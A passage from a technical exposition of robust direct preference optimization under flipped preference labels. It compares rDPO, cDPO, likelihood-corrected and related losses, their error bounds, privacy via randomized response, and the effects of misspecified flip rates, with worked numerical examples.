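ε(1 − ε)[ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z)]² = ε(1 − ε)z².

They conclude that the variance stays bounded if the margins do. This holds at any flip rate ε for the unnormalized loss, but the factor of 1 − 2ε in that loss also shrinks its average and the information it carries about preferences. The normalized loss has the same average as the clean loss, and its variance for a pair with margin z is ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)². The standard deviation is 0.67|z| at ε = 0.2, 2.4|z| at ε = 0.4 and 5.0|z| at ε = 0.45. Exact minimization would give the same result with either loss.

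The earlier comparison of squared errors shows when the lower bias is worth this variance. In the worked example, the corrected estimate of p from n labels is (q − 0.2)/0.6, and its expected squared error is 0.53/n. With one label, this is far worse than the 0.22 of plain DPO and the 0.13 of cDPO. The corrected estimate becomes more accurate than cDPO at eight labels and than plain DPO at 14. It keeps improving with more labels, whereas the other two approach a fixed error. These figures include impossible estimates such as 1.33 and −0.33. Limiting the corrected estimate to between 0 and 1 would reduce its error, which with one label would then equal that of plain DPO.

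### The likelihood correction

A known flip rate can also enter through the model's predictions. The likelihood correction minimizes the negative logarithm of the noisy win probability that the policy predicts for the recorded winner:

L_lik(z) = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)].

This is the exact noisy loss, and cDPO is an upper bound on it. Patrini and colleagues call it forward correction because it passes clean predictions forward through the noise. Xu and colleagues use it for DPO with a flip rate that depends on the pair. When that rate is constant, their loss is the one above.

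Chowdhury and colleagues reject the likelihood correction as biased because its average over flips isn't the clean loss. At z = 2.2 and ε = 0.2, the average is 0.51, while the clean loss is 0.11. But training depends on where the loss is lowest, not on its value. With unlimited labels, the average of L_lik is lowest when the predicted noisy win probability equals p̃. Since ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z) increases with σ(z), this happens only when σ(z) equals p. Patrini and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for any number of classes and for a family of losses that includes the logistic loss. They describe the property as weaker than unbiasedness because it preserves only the minimizer. Their theorem also requires a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

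If a pair's margin z can be fitted independently of other pairs, the two corrections give the same estimate from the same labels. When A wins a share q of the labels, with q between ε and 1 − ε, the likelihood correction sets ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z) equal to q, which leads to the same formula as rDPO. Outside that range, neither loss has a finite optimum, but the likelihood loss levels off as the margin grows, while the rDPO loss falls without limit.

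The difference between preserving the loss and preserving the minimizer matters when the model can't fit the true preferences exactly. Suppose a model with one parameter θ must assign margin θ to one pair and 2θ to another, but annotators prefer the first response 90% of the time in both. No value of θ is right for both pairs. If the pairs are equally common, DPO on unlimited clean labels gives θ = 1.43. On labels with 20% flips, rDPO gives the same value because its average loss equals the clean DPO loss at every θ, while the likelihood correction gives 1.84. The likelihood correction fits noisy win probabilities, which hardly change once a margin is large, so overestimating the second pair's margin further adds less to its loss than fitting the first pair better removes.

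When the model is correct, the likelihood correction is ordinary maximum likelihood on the noisy labels, so by standard theory its estimates vary no more in large samples than those of rDPO.

### Labels that contradict a confident policy

The gradient weight of the likelihood correction, in the form that Xu and colleagues derive, is the DPO weight multiplied by a second factor:

σ(−z) × (1 − 2ε)σ(z) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)].

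Flipping labels at rate ε has the same effect as replacing a fraction 2ε of them with coin tosses. The second factor is then the probability, according to the current policy, that a label is a genuine choice rather than a coin toss. With ε = 0.2, this probability is 0.73 at z = 2.2, 0.6 at z = 0, 0.23 at z = −2.2 and 0.02 at z = −5, where a genuine choice would be very surprising.

A label at z = −5 therefore has a weight of about 0.02 under the likelihood correction, compared with 0.99 under plain DPO and 1.33 under rDPO. The weight peaks at 0.33 when z = −0.69, where the label contradicts the policy slightly. Unlike the constants in cDPO and rDPO, this factor reduces the influence of labels that look wrong.

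The likelihood correction's usefulness depends on the policy being right. If the policy becomes confidently wrong about a kind of pair, the correction gives low weight to the correct labels that could change the policy. At the start of training all margins are zero, so every label has the same weight, (1 − 2ε)/2. The weight stays positive at every finite margin, so a model that can fit each pair separately will still end up agreeing with the flipped labels.

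The same mechanism makes the loss non-convex. At ε = 0.2, the loss levels off at −log ε = 1.61 as z falls and at −log(1 − ε) = 0.22 as z grows, and a function that levels off at two different heights cannot be convex. Training may therefore stop at a local minimum that depends on the starting point, even for a log-linear policy, for which rDPO has no such minima.

### The condition in the 2023 analysis

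Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, compared the two corrections before the rDPO paper. They studied labels flipped on purpose to protect annotators' privacy, a technique called randomized response. The flip rate is σ(−b), where b is the privacy budget, so a smaller budget means more flips. A flip rate of 0.2 corresponds to b = ln 4, about 1.39.

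Their reward is linear, with features of length at most L and parameters of length at most B. The rewards of two responses can therefore differ by up to 2LB, so the smallest possible clean win probability is σ(−2LB). Their error bound for the likelihood correction requires b > 2LB, so the flip rate must be below this probability. This condition is severe. If reward differences can reach 2.20, the flip rate must be below 10%, which excludes the worked example, and if they can reach 5, it must be below 0.7%.

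The condition arises because the proof requires the loss for each label to be convex at every margin the model can produce. The second derivatives in the proof show that the loss for one label is convex only where z > −b/2, so the budget b must be more than twice the largest margin. With margins up to 2LB, b must exceed 4LB. This is stricter than the theorem's condition because the proof treats the largest margin as LB up to a constant. For margins up to 2.20, the flip rate would have to be below 1.2%.

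Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan then turn to the unbiased loss, which is convex at every flip rate below one half and has an error bound for all of them. This is a good reason to prefer it for a proof, but it doesn't show that the likelihood correction fails at higher flip rates. Convexity of every label's loss at every margin is sufficient for their argument and not necessary for accurate estimation. At the true margin, the average second derivative of the likelihood loss is

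(1 − 2ε)²[σ(z)σ(−z)]² / [p̃(1 − p̃)],

which is positive for every ε below one half. Near the truth, the average loss therefore curves upwards even where the losses for some individual labels curve downwards. What the condition leaves open is whether an optimizer finds this minimum and how large the error is in a finite sample.

Classification experiments give some support to the likelihood correction. Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on image and text datasets, and the forward correction did better than the backward one. They consider it important in practice that the forward correction needs no explicit matrix inversion. With two classes and a single flip rate, inversion is only a division by 1 − 2ε, so this advantage may be smaller for preference data. Their experiments also used classifiers, for which the size of the margin matters less than in DPO.

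### The four losses compared

The following table compares the losses for ε = 0.2 and a clean win probability of 0.9, for which the true margin is 2.20.

| | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Likelihood correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin learned from unlimited labels | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Gradient weight | σ(−z) | σ(−z) − ε | σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | σ(−z)(1 − 2ε)σ(z)/[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)] |
| Weight at z = −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
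| Weight at z = 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Weight at z = 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Convex in the margin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for z above −0.69 |
| Pair labelled once | No finite optimum; loss approaches 0 | Optimum at 1.39 | No finite optimum; loss falls without limit | No finite optimum; loss approaches 0.22 |

The first and last rows show a tradeoff. The two methods that learn the right margin from unlimited labels have no finite optimum for a pair labelled once. cDPO has a finite optimum for such a pair, but it learns the wrong margin from unlimited labels.

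### Reward models and other losses

The proof of the unbiasedness lemma does not depend on the form of ℓ, so the correction applies to other losses. For a separate reward model, z becomes the difference between the two predicted rewards. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the policy, and Chowdhury and colleagues call the full procedure robust PPO.

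Corrected in the same way, the IPO loss (z − ½)² becomes, apart from a constant,

(z − 1/[2(1 − 2ε)])².

The correction moves the target margin from 0.5 to 0.83 at ε = 0.2, and a pair with one label still has a finite optimum. In the worked example, the margin learned from unlimited labels rises from 0.24 to 0.40, its value with clean labels. Apart from the constant, the corrected loss is a multiple of the ordinary IPO loss with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε, because z is proportional to β. Anyone who tunes β for IPO on clean validation data can therefore obtain the correction without knowing the flip rate.

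The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which SLiC uses, does not meet the symmetry condition for convexity because its curvature is concentrated at different margins for the two labels. At ε = 0.2, the slope of the corrected loss is −1.33 below z = −1, −1.67 between −1 and 1, and −0.33 above 1. The corrected loss is non-convex because it becomes steeper at z = −1, and it has no lower bound because it keeps falling above z = 1. Natarajan and colleagues show that, with enough data and bounded parameters, the total corrected loss of a linear classifier is close to a convex function, because its average is the clean hinge loss, which is convex. They propose minimizing the largest convex function below the total corrected loss, but acknowledge that this function is generally difficult to compute.

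Chowdhury and colleagues also extend the correction to rankings of K responses. They assume that noise is equally likely to replace the true ranking with any of the others. The corrected loss then subtracts a multiple of the loss for every other ranking, of which there are 23 for four responses. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to a version of DPO that scores individual segments of a response. Its printed formula has the same loss in both terms, so it reduces to the uncorrected loss. For the correction to have any effect, the second term must use the loss with the two responses exchanged.

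## How the error bounds grow with the flip rate

With unlimited labels, the rDPO loss has its minimum at the true margins, whatever the flip rate. With only n labels, the learned margins differ from the true ones, and flips increase the error. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error in two theorems. One limits the distance between the learned and true parameters, and the other converts this distance into lost reward.

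The strongest results concern log-linear policies, in which log π_θ(y|x) equals θ · φ(x, y) up to a constant for each prompt, and φ(x, y) is a fixed vector of d features. In a language model, the features could be the output of the last hidden layer and θ the weights of the layer above it, so that training changes only those weights.

### The two theorems

Let u_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in training pair i. If θ̂ minimizes the average rDPO loss and θ* is the true parameter, then β(θ̂ − θ*) · u_i is the error in that pair's margin. The theorem on parameters measures the overall error by the root mean square of (θ̂ − θ*) · u_i over the n training pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, this is at most

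C/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The theorem does not specify the constant C. γ is the smallest value of σ(z)σ(−z) over all margins z that the policies under consideration can produce, so it is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the margins grow. Multiplying the bound by β gives a typical margin error of order √(d/n)/(γ(1 − 2ε)).

The factor √(d/n) is the usual one in statistics. If the data consisted of d unrelated pairs with n/d labels each, the error in each margin would shrink as 1/√(n/d) = √(d/n).

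The theorem on reward assumes that rewards lie between 0 and r_max. The suboptimality gap is then at most r_max√(κ/2) times the parameter error, where κ is a coverage factor. To compute κ, take any direction in feature space and divide the variance of the features among a policy's responses by the variance among the reference policy's responses. The largest such ratio, over all directions and all policies in the class, is κ. Together the theorems give a gap of order

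r_max√κ/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

provided that the training pairs differ in every direction of feature space.

This gap compares average rewards without the KL penalty, but its best policy, π*, maximizes reward minus that penalty. A learned policy with exaggerated margins can move further from the reference policy and have a higher average reward than π*, which makes the gap negative. With the penalty included, the formula for π* gives a shortfall of exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*), which is never negative. For small errors, this shortfall is proportional to the square of the parameter error, so it falls as 1/n and grows with the flip rate as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

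### Where the factor comes from

The proof uses the unnormalized rDPO loss, (1 − 2ε)L_rDPO, and compares how noisy its gradient is at the true parameter with how sharply the loss curves.

Let t_i be 1 if the label of pair i says A and 0 if it says B, and let p̃_i be the noisy win probability of A. At the true parameter, the gradient of the loss for this pair is −β(t_i − p̃_i)u_i. Its expected value is zero, since p̃_i is the probability that t_i is 1. In the worked example, t_i − p̃_i is 0.26 for 74% of the labels and −0.74 for the other 26%, which averages to zero. Since t_i − p̃_i never exceeds 1 in size, the average gradient over n independent labels differs from zero only by chance error of order β√(d/n).

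The curvature of the loss for one pair, as a function of its margin z, is (1 − 2ε)σ(z)σ(−z), which is at least (1 − 2ε)γ. Since the margin is β times a linear function of θ, the curvature in θ has an additional factor of β².

The minimum of the measured loss lies roughly where the curvature times the distance from θ* equals the size of the gradient noise. Dividing the noise, β√(d/n), by the curvature, β²γ(1 − 2ε), gives the bound on that distance. Flips have little effect on the size of the noise, but they multiply the curvature by 1 − 2ε, so the same noise moves the minimum further from θ*.

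The proof of the reward gap bound builds on the parameter theorem. The difference in average reward between two policies is at most r_max times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence. For log-linear policies, the KL divergence is half the variance of (θ̂ − θ*) · φ over responses from a policy whose parameters lie on the line between θ̂ and θ*. The coverage factor relates that variance to the variance in the training data, where the parameter theorem bounds the error.

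### What each premise does

The gradient has zero mean only if the flip rate is known and constant. If the loss uses the wrong ε, or if the true rate differs between pairs, the average of t_i minus the assumed p̃_i is no longer zero, and more data does not remove the difference. The size of the chance gradient also depends on the flips being independent.

The same step requires the true preferences to be realizable, meaning that some θ* in the policy class gives the correct clean win probability for every pair. If no such θ* exists, rDPO still approaches the policy that DPO would learn from unlimited clean labels, as in the earlier one-parameter example. But that policy has its own errors, which the theorem's bound does not include. Chowdhury and colleagues note that similar bounds hold if the Bradley-Terry model is replaced with the Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution function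 instead of the sigmoid, though the analyst must know which model applies.

Bounds on the parameters and features keep γ above zero. If |θ| ≤ B and the features have length at most L, margins cannot exceed 4βLB, and

γ = 1/(2 + e^(−4βLB) + e^(4βLB)).

The bound on θ also guarantees that the rDPO loss has a minimum. A further condition requires the entries of θ to sum to zero, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant.

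The parameter theorem doesn't need coverage, because it measures errors only on the training pairs. The proof needs coverage to bound errors on the responses that the learned policy will produce. Suppose that the reference policy is always polite. The training pairs then contain no information about the value of politeness, so the learned value can have the wrong sign even when the margins on those pairs are exactly right. The policy may then become rude, and the parameter theorem doesn't bound the resulting loss. The coverage premise rules this out by requiring the reference policy's responses to vary in every direction. Even then, κ can be large. Chowdhury and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect κ to depend on the number of features, and it can be of order d.

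### The cost in data

For log-linear policies with good coverage, the bound on the gap falls below a target Δ once n is of order

κd/(Δ²γ²β²(1 − 2ε)²),

with r_max as the unit of reward. On clean labels, the same formula applies to plain DPO with ε = 0. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. That is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

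This comparison divides one upper bound by another, so it need not give the true cost. For a single pair with many labels, an exact calculation is possible. The variance of a label is p̃(1 − p̃) and the curvature is (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), so the standard error of the learned margin is

√(p̃(1 − p̃)/n) / [(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p)].

With n clean labels, the standard error of the estimated margin is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the true preference probability. Flipping labels at rate ε changes the observed probability to p̃ and multiplies the standard error by √(p̃(1 − p̃)/[p(1 − p)])/(1 − 2ε). For an evenly matched pair, p and p̃ are both one half, so this factor is 1/(1 − 2ε). For every other pair it is larger. In the worked example, where p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the factor is √(0.1924/0.09)/0.6, or 2.4, compared with 1.7 for an evenly matched pair. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the margin of 2.20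 is 0.26 with flips and 0.11 without.

Squaring the ratio gives the number of flipped labels that are worth one clean label:

| Flip rate ε | p = 0.5, equal to 1/(1 − 2ε)² | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 16 | 134 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 68 | 607 |

The difference arises because the variance of a noisy label, p̃(1 − p̃), equals (1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p) + ε(1 − ε). Clean labels for a near-certain pair hardly vary, so a few dissenting labels measure the margin fairly precisely. Flips add a variance of ε(1 − ε) however certain the preference is, which makes the few genuine dissents hard to distinguish from flipped labels. The theorem does not reflect this effect because it uses the same limit on label noise at every flip rate. That limit is loosest for clean labels, so the bound overstates the error more without flips than with them.

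The extra error may not matter much for the choice between A and B. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.26 in the margin changes the policy's odds by a factor of about 13, but training has already raised those odds by a factor of 3.5 billion. The error matters more when the same parameters also affect closer comparisons.

For a single pair, a better loss cannot avoid the extra error caused by label flips, because the squared standard error equals the inverse of the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much information data contain about a parameter. When pairs share parameters, the likelihood correction can reduce the extra error somewhat by giving more weight to more informative labels.

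### A lower bound from deliberate flips

Randomized response provides a setting in which the flip rate is known by design. The privacy budget b, which sets the flip rate at σ(−b), limits what the recorded label reveals: changing the true choice may change the probability of any recorded label by a factor of at most e^b. This factor equals (1 − ε)/ε, so

1/(1 − 2ε) = (e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1).

A budget of 1 corresponds to a flip rate of 27%, at which even pairs require 4.7 times as much data as they would without flips. A budget of 0.5 corresponds to a flip rate of 38% and 17 times as much data, and a budget of 0.1 to 47.5% and about 400 times as much. For a small budget b, the multiplier is close to 4/b², so halving the budget quadruples the data required.

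Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan proved that no estimator can do much better. Their reward is linear in d features. For every estimator that respects the budget, and for the least favourable true parameter, the expected squared error is at least of order

d/n + d/((e^b − 1)²n).

The error is again the mean square over the training pairs, with a small addition for directions without data. Since e^b − 1 equals (1 − 2ε)/ε, the lower bound in terms of the flip rate is

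(d/n) · [1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²].

The upper bound on the squared error for the unbiased loss grows with the flip rate ε as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Dividing this factor by the square bracket in the lower bound gives 1/[(1 − 2ε)² + ε²], which is 1 when there are no flips and reaches its maximum of 5 at ε = 0.4. The corresponding ratio for the error itself is at most √5, about 2.2, so the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is the best possible up to a constant.

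The proof constructs a large set of candidate parameters that are far enough apart to count as different answers but produce nearly the same labels. An accurate estimator would have to tell the candidates apart, which is impossible by Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, if the labels carry too little information. Flips reduce this information, and for pairs near p = 0.5 they multiply the amount in each label by (1 − 2ε)².

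When n is large, the candidates in the proof all lie close to zero, so the preference in every pair is nearly even. The lower bound therefore agrees with the table's p = 0.5 column and contains no factor for near-certain preferences. The bound also applies to accidental flips at a constant rate, since these produce the same data and an estimator that doesn't know the rate can't do better than one that does.

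Randomly flipping labels to protect privacy, known as randomized response, adds more error than necessary if annotators trust the learner with their true choices and only the resulting reward model has to keep those choices private. In that case, the learner can add noise once, to the training objective. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan show that the additional error is then of order 1/(bn) for n labels and a privacy budget b, compared with 1/(b√n) for small budgets under randomized response. Adding noise to the objective also gave smaller errors in their simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons and budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but this method can't be used when the labels are flipped by accident.

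### The constant γ

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1/γ, which can be much larger than the effect of flips. γ is 0.09 if margins can reach 2.20, 0.0066 if they can reach 5, and 0.000045 if they can reach 10. The required number of pairs includes a factor of 1/γ², so raising the maximum margin from 2.20 to 10 multiplies that number by about four million. Raising the flip rate from zero to 40% multiplies it by 25.

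Part of this dependence is present in the actual error. The exact standard error for a single pair has p(1 − p) in its denominator, so with flips, the error for a near-certain pair grows as 1/[p(1 − p)], compared with only the square root of that for clean labels. But the theorem applies the worst case to every pair, so a few near-certain pairs determine γ even when the rest are close to even.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan leave open the problem of making the bound depend less strongly on the margin range, and suggest that special properties of the logistic loss might help. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) write in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that the factor involving this range appears in nearly all results on learning from preferences under the Bradley-Terry model.

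By a rough calculation, the bound requires far more data than is used in practice. Suppose there are 1,000 features, κ is also 1,000, β = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.09. With all unspecified constants set to one, a gap of 10% of the maximum reward requires 3.4 trillion preference pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 10,000 in the film-review experiment. The theorems describe how error scales with the flip rate and the amount of data, but they are of no use for choosing the size of a dataset.

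Increasing the penalty coefficient β lowers the 1/β factor in the bound but raises the 1/γ factor, so Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that β needs careful tuning. If LB is fixed, the bound is smallest when 4βLB is about 1.5. But changing β with B fixed also changes the true rewards, since a reward difference is β times a difference in log-ratios. If the rewards are fixed, the range of true margins does not depend on β. If B also scales as 1/β, γ stays constant and the bound is proportional to 1/β, because the same error in a margin produces a larger error in the policy when β is smaller.

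### A faster rate for the same method

The rDPO paper's abstract gives an error of order √(d/n), which holds only when the training pairs differ in every direction. In general, the paper's bound on the gap has an additional term of order √κ(d/n)^(1/4).

The (d/n)^(1/4) term arises when the proof moves from the training pairs to the reference policy. The sample may, by chance, vary less in some direction than the reference policy does. To account for this, the proof adds a small number λ to the variance in every direction. This λ is used only in the analysis, not in training. It adds B√λ to the parameter bound, up to a constant. The proof sets λ to order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, so B√λ is of order (d/n)^(1/4).

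Halving an error that falls as n^(−1/4) requires 16 times as much data, compared with four times for n^(−1/2). The additional term also does not depend on the flip rate. It eventually dominates as n grows, so in the general case the bound is not very informative about the effect of the flip rate on large datasets.

Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/2) for the general case, again up to logarithmic factors. They use the same algorithm, rDPO, so the improvement comes entirely from the analysis. They show that λ can be as small as order d/n, up to a logarithm, which makes B√λ of order √(d/n), the same as the main term. The bound still depends on the flip rate through the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), and it keeps the factors √κ and 1/γ.

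Their proof treats preference learning as logistic regression. For a log-linear policy, the clean labels follow a logistic model with inputs u_i and coefficients β(θ* − θ_ref), where θ_ref is the reference policy's parameter vector. The same estimation theorem therefore applies to DPO and to separate linear reward models, which differ only in the coverage they need. A method with a separate reward model can judge each policy pessimistically, by the lowest reward compatible with the data, and then needs coverage only of the comparison policy. DPO lacks this safeguard and needs coverage of every policy in the class, which can be a much stronger condition. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard DPO cannot avoid this kind of dependence.

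### Neural policies and general classes

When θ contains all the weights of a neural network, the parameter bound of Chowdhury and colleagues has another term, of order

B√(α₂/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B).

Here α₁ limits how fast the network's output changes with its weights, and α₂ limits how fast that rate of change varies. For a log-linear policy, α₂ is zero and the α₂ term disappears. For other networks, the term is present even without flips, grows with the flip rate, and does not depend on the amount of data.

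The term comes from the curvature step of the proof. A network's second derivatives can make the loss curve downwards, and the proof subtracts the largest possible amount of this curvature. Both parameter vectors have length at most B, so the measured error cannot exceed 4α₁B even without the theorem. The theorem therefore adds information only for networks that are close to linear in their weights. It leaves open whether rDPO works on other networks.

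*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a guarantee without this term. It modifies DPO in two ways. First, it replaces log(π/π_ref) in the margin with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). This corresponds to adding a second penalty, based on the χ² divergence, which rises steeply when a policy makes rare responses much more likely. Second, it replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between 2σ(z) − 1 and the label, where the label is coded as 1 or −1 and divided by 1 − 2ε.

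On average, scaling the labels removes the effect of flips. In the worked example, the coded labels become 1.67 and −1.67, and the average label is 0.48 × 1.67 = 0.8. This is the same as the average for clean labels, 2 × 0.9 − 1.

For a finite class of |Π| policies, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C_π · √(log(|Π|/ζ)/n)/(1 − 2ε)

with probability at least 1 − ζ. R is the maximum reward, and V limits the margins that policies in the class can produce. For log-linear policies, log|Π| plays roughly the role of d. The bound falls as n^(−1/2) for any such class, including one of neural networks, and its dependence on the flip rate is again the best possible.

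The learned policy is compared with a policy π, and the coverage factor C_π is the average of π/π_ref over π's responses. If π always gives the same response, C_π is 2 when the reference policy gives that response half the time, and a million when it gives it once in a million attempts. Only π needs coverage, because the χ² penalty makes the method pessimistic.

The proof bounds the error in predicted probabilities, as in ordinary least-squares regression, so it does not depend on the network's curvature. Converting this into an error in rewards introduces the factor e^(2R), which is about 81 for a maximum reward of 2.2 and 22,000 for a maximum of 5, so the bound still grows exponentially with the reward range. The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for the modified objective and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can guarantee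 for a neural network. *Square χPO* shows that random flips alone do not prevent the error from vanishing, but its algorithm differs from rDPO, so it leaves open whether rDPO's error vanishes for neural policies.

### Finitely many training steps

The rDPO theorems, too, describe the exact minimizer of the loss, whereas practical training stops after a limited number of steps. For linear rewards and data that vary in every direction, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan prove that stochastic gradient descent with the unbiased loss is accurate after using each label once. The error still falls as n^(−1/2), apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly with n, and the flip rate still enters as 1/(1 − 2ε).

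Im and Li study early stopping without any correction. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, and applies only while the training loss is within a constant factor of its starting value. It bounds the share of new pairs for which the learned margin has the wrong sign.

They assume that prompts fall into two clusters. In one cluster, a particular answer token is always the right one, and in the other cluster a different token is. The last hidden state of the network, scaled to length one, is scattered around one of two mean directions. A number k describes how tightly the states concentrate around these directions relative to the number of dimensions d. If the clusters are far enough apart and the flip rate satisfies

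ε ≤ ½ − O(((2 + k)/k) · √(log N/N)),

where N is the number of training samples, then the share of wrongly ordered pairs is, with high probability, at most a constant times

exp(−dk²/(5(2 + k))).

For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the exponential is about e^(−82) at k = 0.5 and 0.02 at k = 0.1. It does not contain the flip rate, so flips leave this guarantee unchanged up to the threshold. More data moves the threshold closer to 50%.

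This is compatible with the bias of plain DPO, because the theorem covers only which response is ahead, not whether the margins are the right size. With only two clusters, there is also little opportunity for a reversal like the one in the three-trait example.

The condition on ε requires the amount of data N to be large enough that N/log N is at least of order 1/(1 − 2ε)². Up to a logarithm, flips therefore increase the data needed by the same factor as for the corrected loss, even though the aim here is only to get the ranking right.

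Im and Li also show that at ε = ½ the expected share of wrong orderings is exactly one half and its second derivative with respect to ε is zero. Both results follow because replacing ε with 1 − ε swaps right and wrong orderings. With well-separated clusters and many samples, the expected share of wrong orderings therefore stays nearly flat at first and rises steeply as the flip rate nears 50%.

To check the assumption about clusters, they measured hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, on short statements that express or reject a given attitude. The states' lengths varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to the cluster mean was 0.96. These statements fit a two-cluster model unusually well because each calls for one of two fixed answers. A dataset of open-ended conversations has no comparable division, so the theorem applies to it at most by analogy.

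## Unknown flip rates and the cost of guessing wrong

The error bounds for rDPO assume that the loss uses the true flip rate ε. Under randomized response, the learner knows ε because it is part of the design. When flips are accidental, ε is unknown, so the loss has to use an assumed rate ε′ that may differ from it.

### What rDPO learns from the wrong rate

With unlimited labels for a pair, the average rDPO loss is lowest where

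σ(z) = (p̃ − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′).

This is the flip formula solved for the clean probability, with ε′ in place of ε. In the worked example, p̃ is 0.74. A guess of 0.1 gives 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, so the margin is 1.39 instead of the true 2.20. A guess of 0.3 gives 0.44/0.4 = 1.1. A sigmoid is always below 1, so no margin can match this value and the average loss has no minimum. Once the margin z is large, the loss falls by about 0.1 for each unit increase in z.

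Subtracting ½ from both sides gives the general effect:

σ(z) − ½ = [(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′)] · (p − ½).

If the guess is too low, the factor in square brackets is below 1 and some shrinkage remains. The result is the same as for plain DPO on labels with a flip rate of (ε − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′), which is 12.5% for a guess of 0.1. If the guess is too high, the factor exceeds 1 and the loss exaggerates every preference. With a true flip rate of 0.2, rDPO learns these margins:

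| Assumed rate ε′ | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.68 | 2.44 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 | No finite margin |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | No finite margin | No finite margin |

Errors of the same size in ε′ have very different effects. For the pair with p = 0.9 and a true flip rate of 0.2, a guess of 0.15 lowers the margin by 0.52, while a guess of 0.25 raises it by 1.69. With β = 0.1, the higher guess makes the policy's odds in favour of A 23 million times what they would be with the correct rate.

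If pairs share no parameters, a pair has a finite margin only when the assumed flip rate ε′ is below the share of observed labels that favor the weaker response. With a true flip rate of 0.2, that share is 0.26 if the stronger response is preferred with probability p = 0.9, and 0.206 if p = 0.99, so near-certain pairs leave almost no room for overestimating the flip rate. When pairs do share parameters, other pairs can keep the margin finite even if ε′ is too high.

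Training with the likelihood correction gives the same margins as rDPO wherever the table has a finite entry. Elsewhere, its loss levels off as the margin grows, so the gradient pushing the margin up shrinks.

Assuming a flip rate can also do harm when no labels are flipped. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, plain DPO's parameter estimates had a relative error of 0.162 on clean labels, compared with 0.445 for rDPO and 0.311 for a likelihood robust to misclassified labels that J. B. Copas introduced in 1988. rDPO's error on clean labels was larger than its average of 0.406 on labels with 10% to 40% flips.

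### What the labels reveal about the rate

Labels on a single pair cannot determine the flip rate, no matter how many there are. If A wins 74% of the time, the clean probability could be 0.74 with no flips, 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.1, or 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.2. The labels only rule out flip rates above 0.26, which would require a clean probability above 1. Labels on several pairs with unrelated margins still give only an upper limit on the flip rate, which is the lowest of the pairs' individual limits.

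To learn more, the model has to connect the pairs. Suppose that rewards are a function of a few features, so that the reward difference d for one pair depends on the same parameters as the differences for others. The noisy win probability is then a curve,

p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d),

which rises from a floor of ε to a ceiling of 1 − ε. If the data include pairs with very large reward differences, the weaker response still wins a share ε of their labels, and this share identifies the rate.

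Close pairs don't reach the floor or the ceiling. For small d, σ(d) is approximately ½ + d/4, so

p̃ ≈ ½ + (1 − 2ε)d/4.

When reward differences are small, the probability that a response is labeled the winner depends almost entirely on the product of 1 − 2ε and the reward difference, where ε is the flip rate. A flip rate of 0.2 therefore has nearly the same effect as multiplying all rewards by 0.6 with no flips. At a reward difference of 1, the win probability is 0.639 with the flips and 0.646 with the smaller rewards, a gap of about one standard error with 4,700 labels. At a difference of 5, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.95, and a few dozen labels are enough to distinguish the two cases.

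In a dataset with only close pairs, a wrong guess of the flip rate has roughly the same effect as changing β. It multiplies all margins by about (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′) without changing their order. The wrong guess causes problems when the policy extrapolates from these pairs to clear-cut ones.

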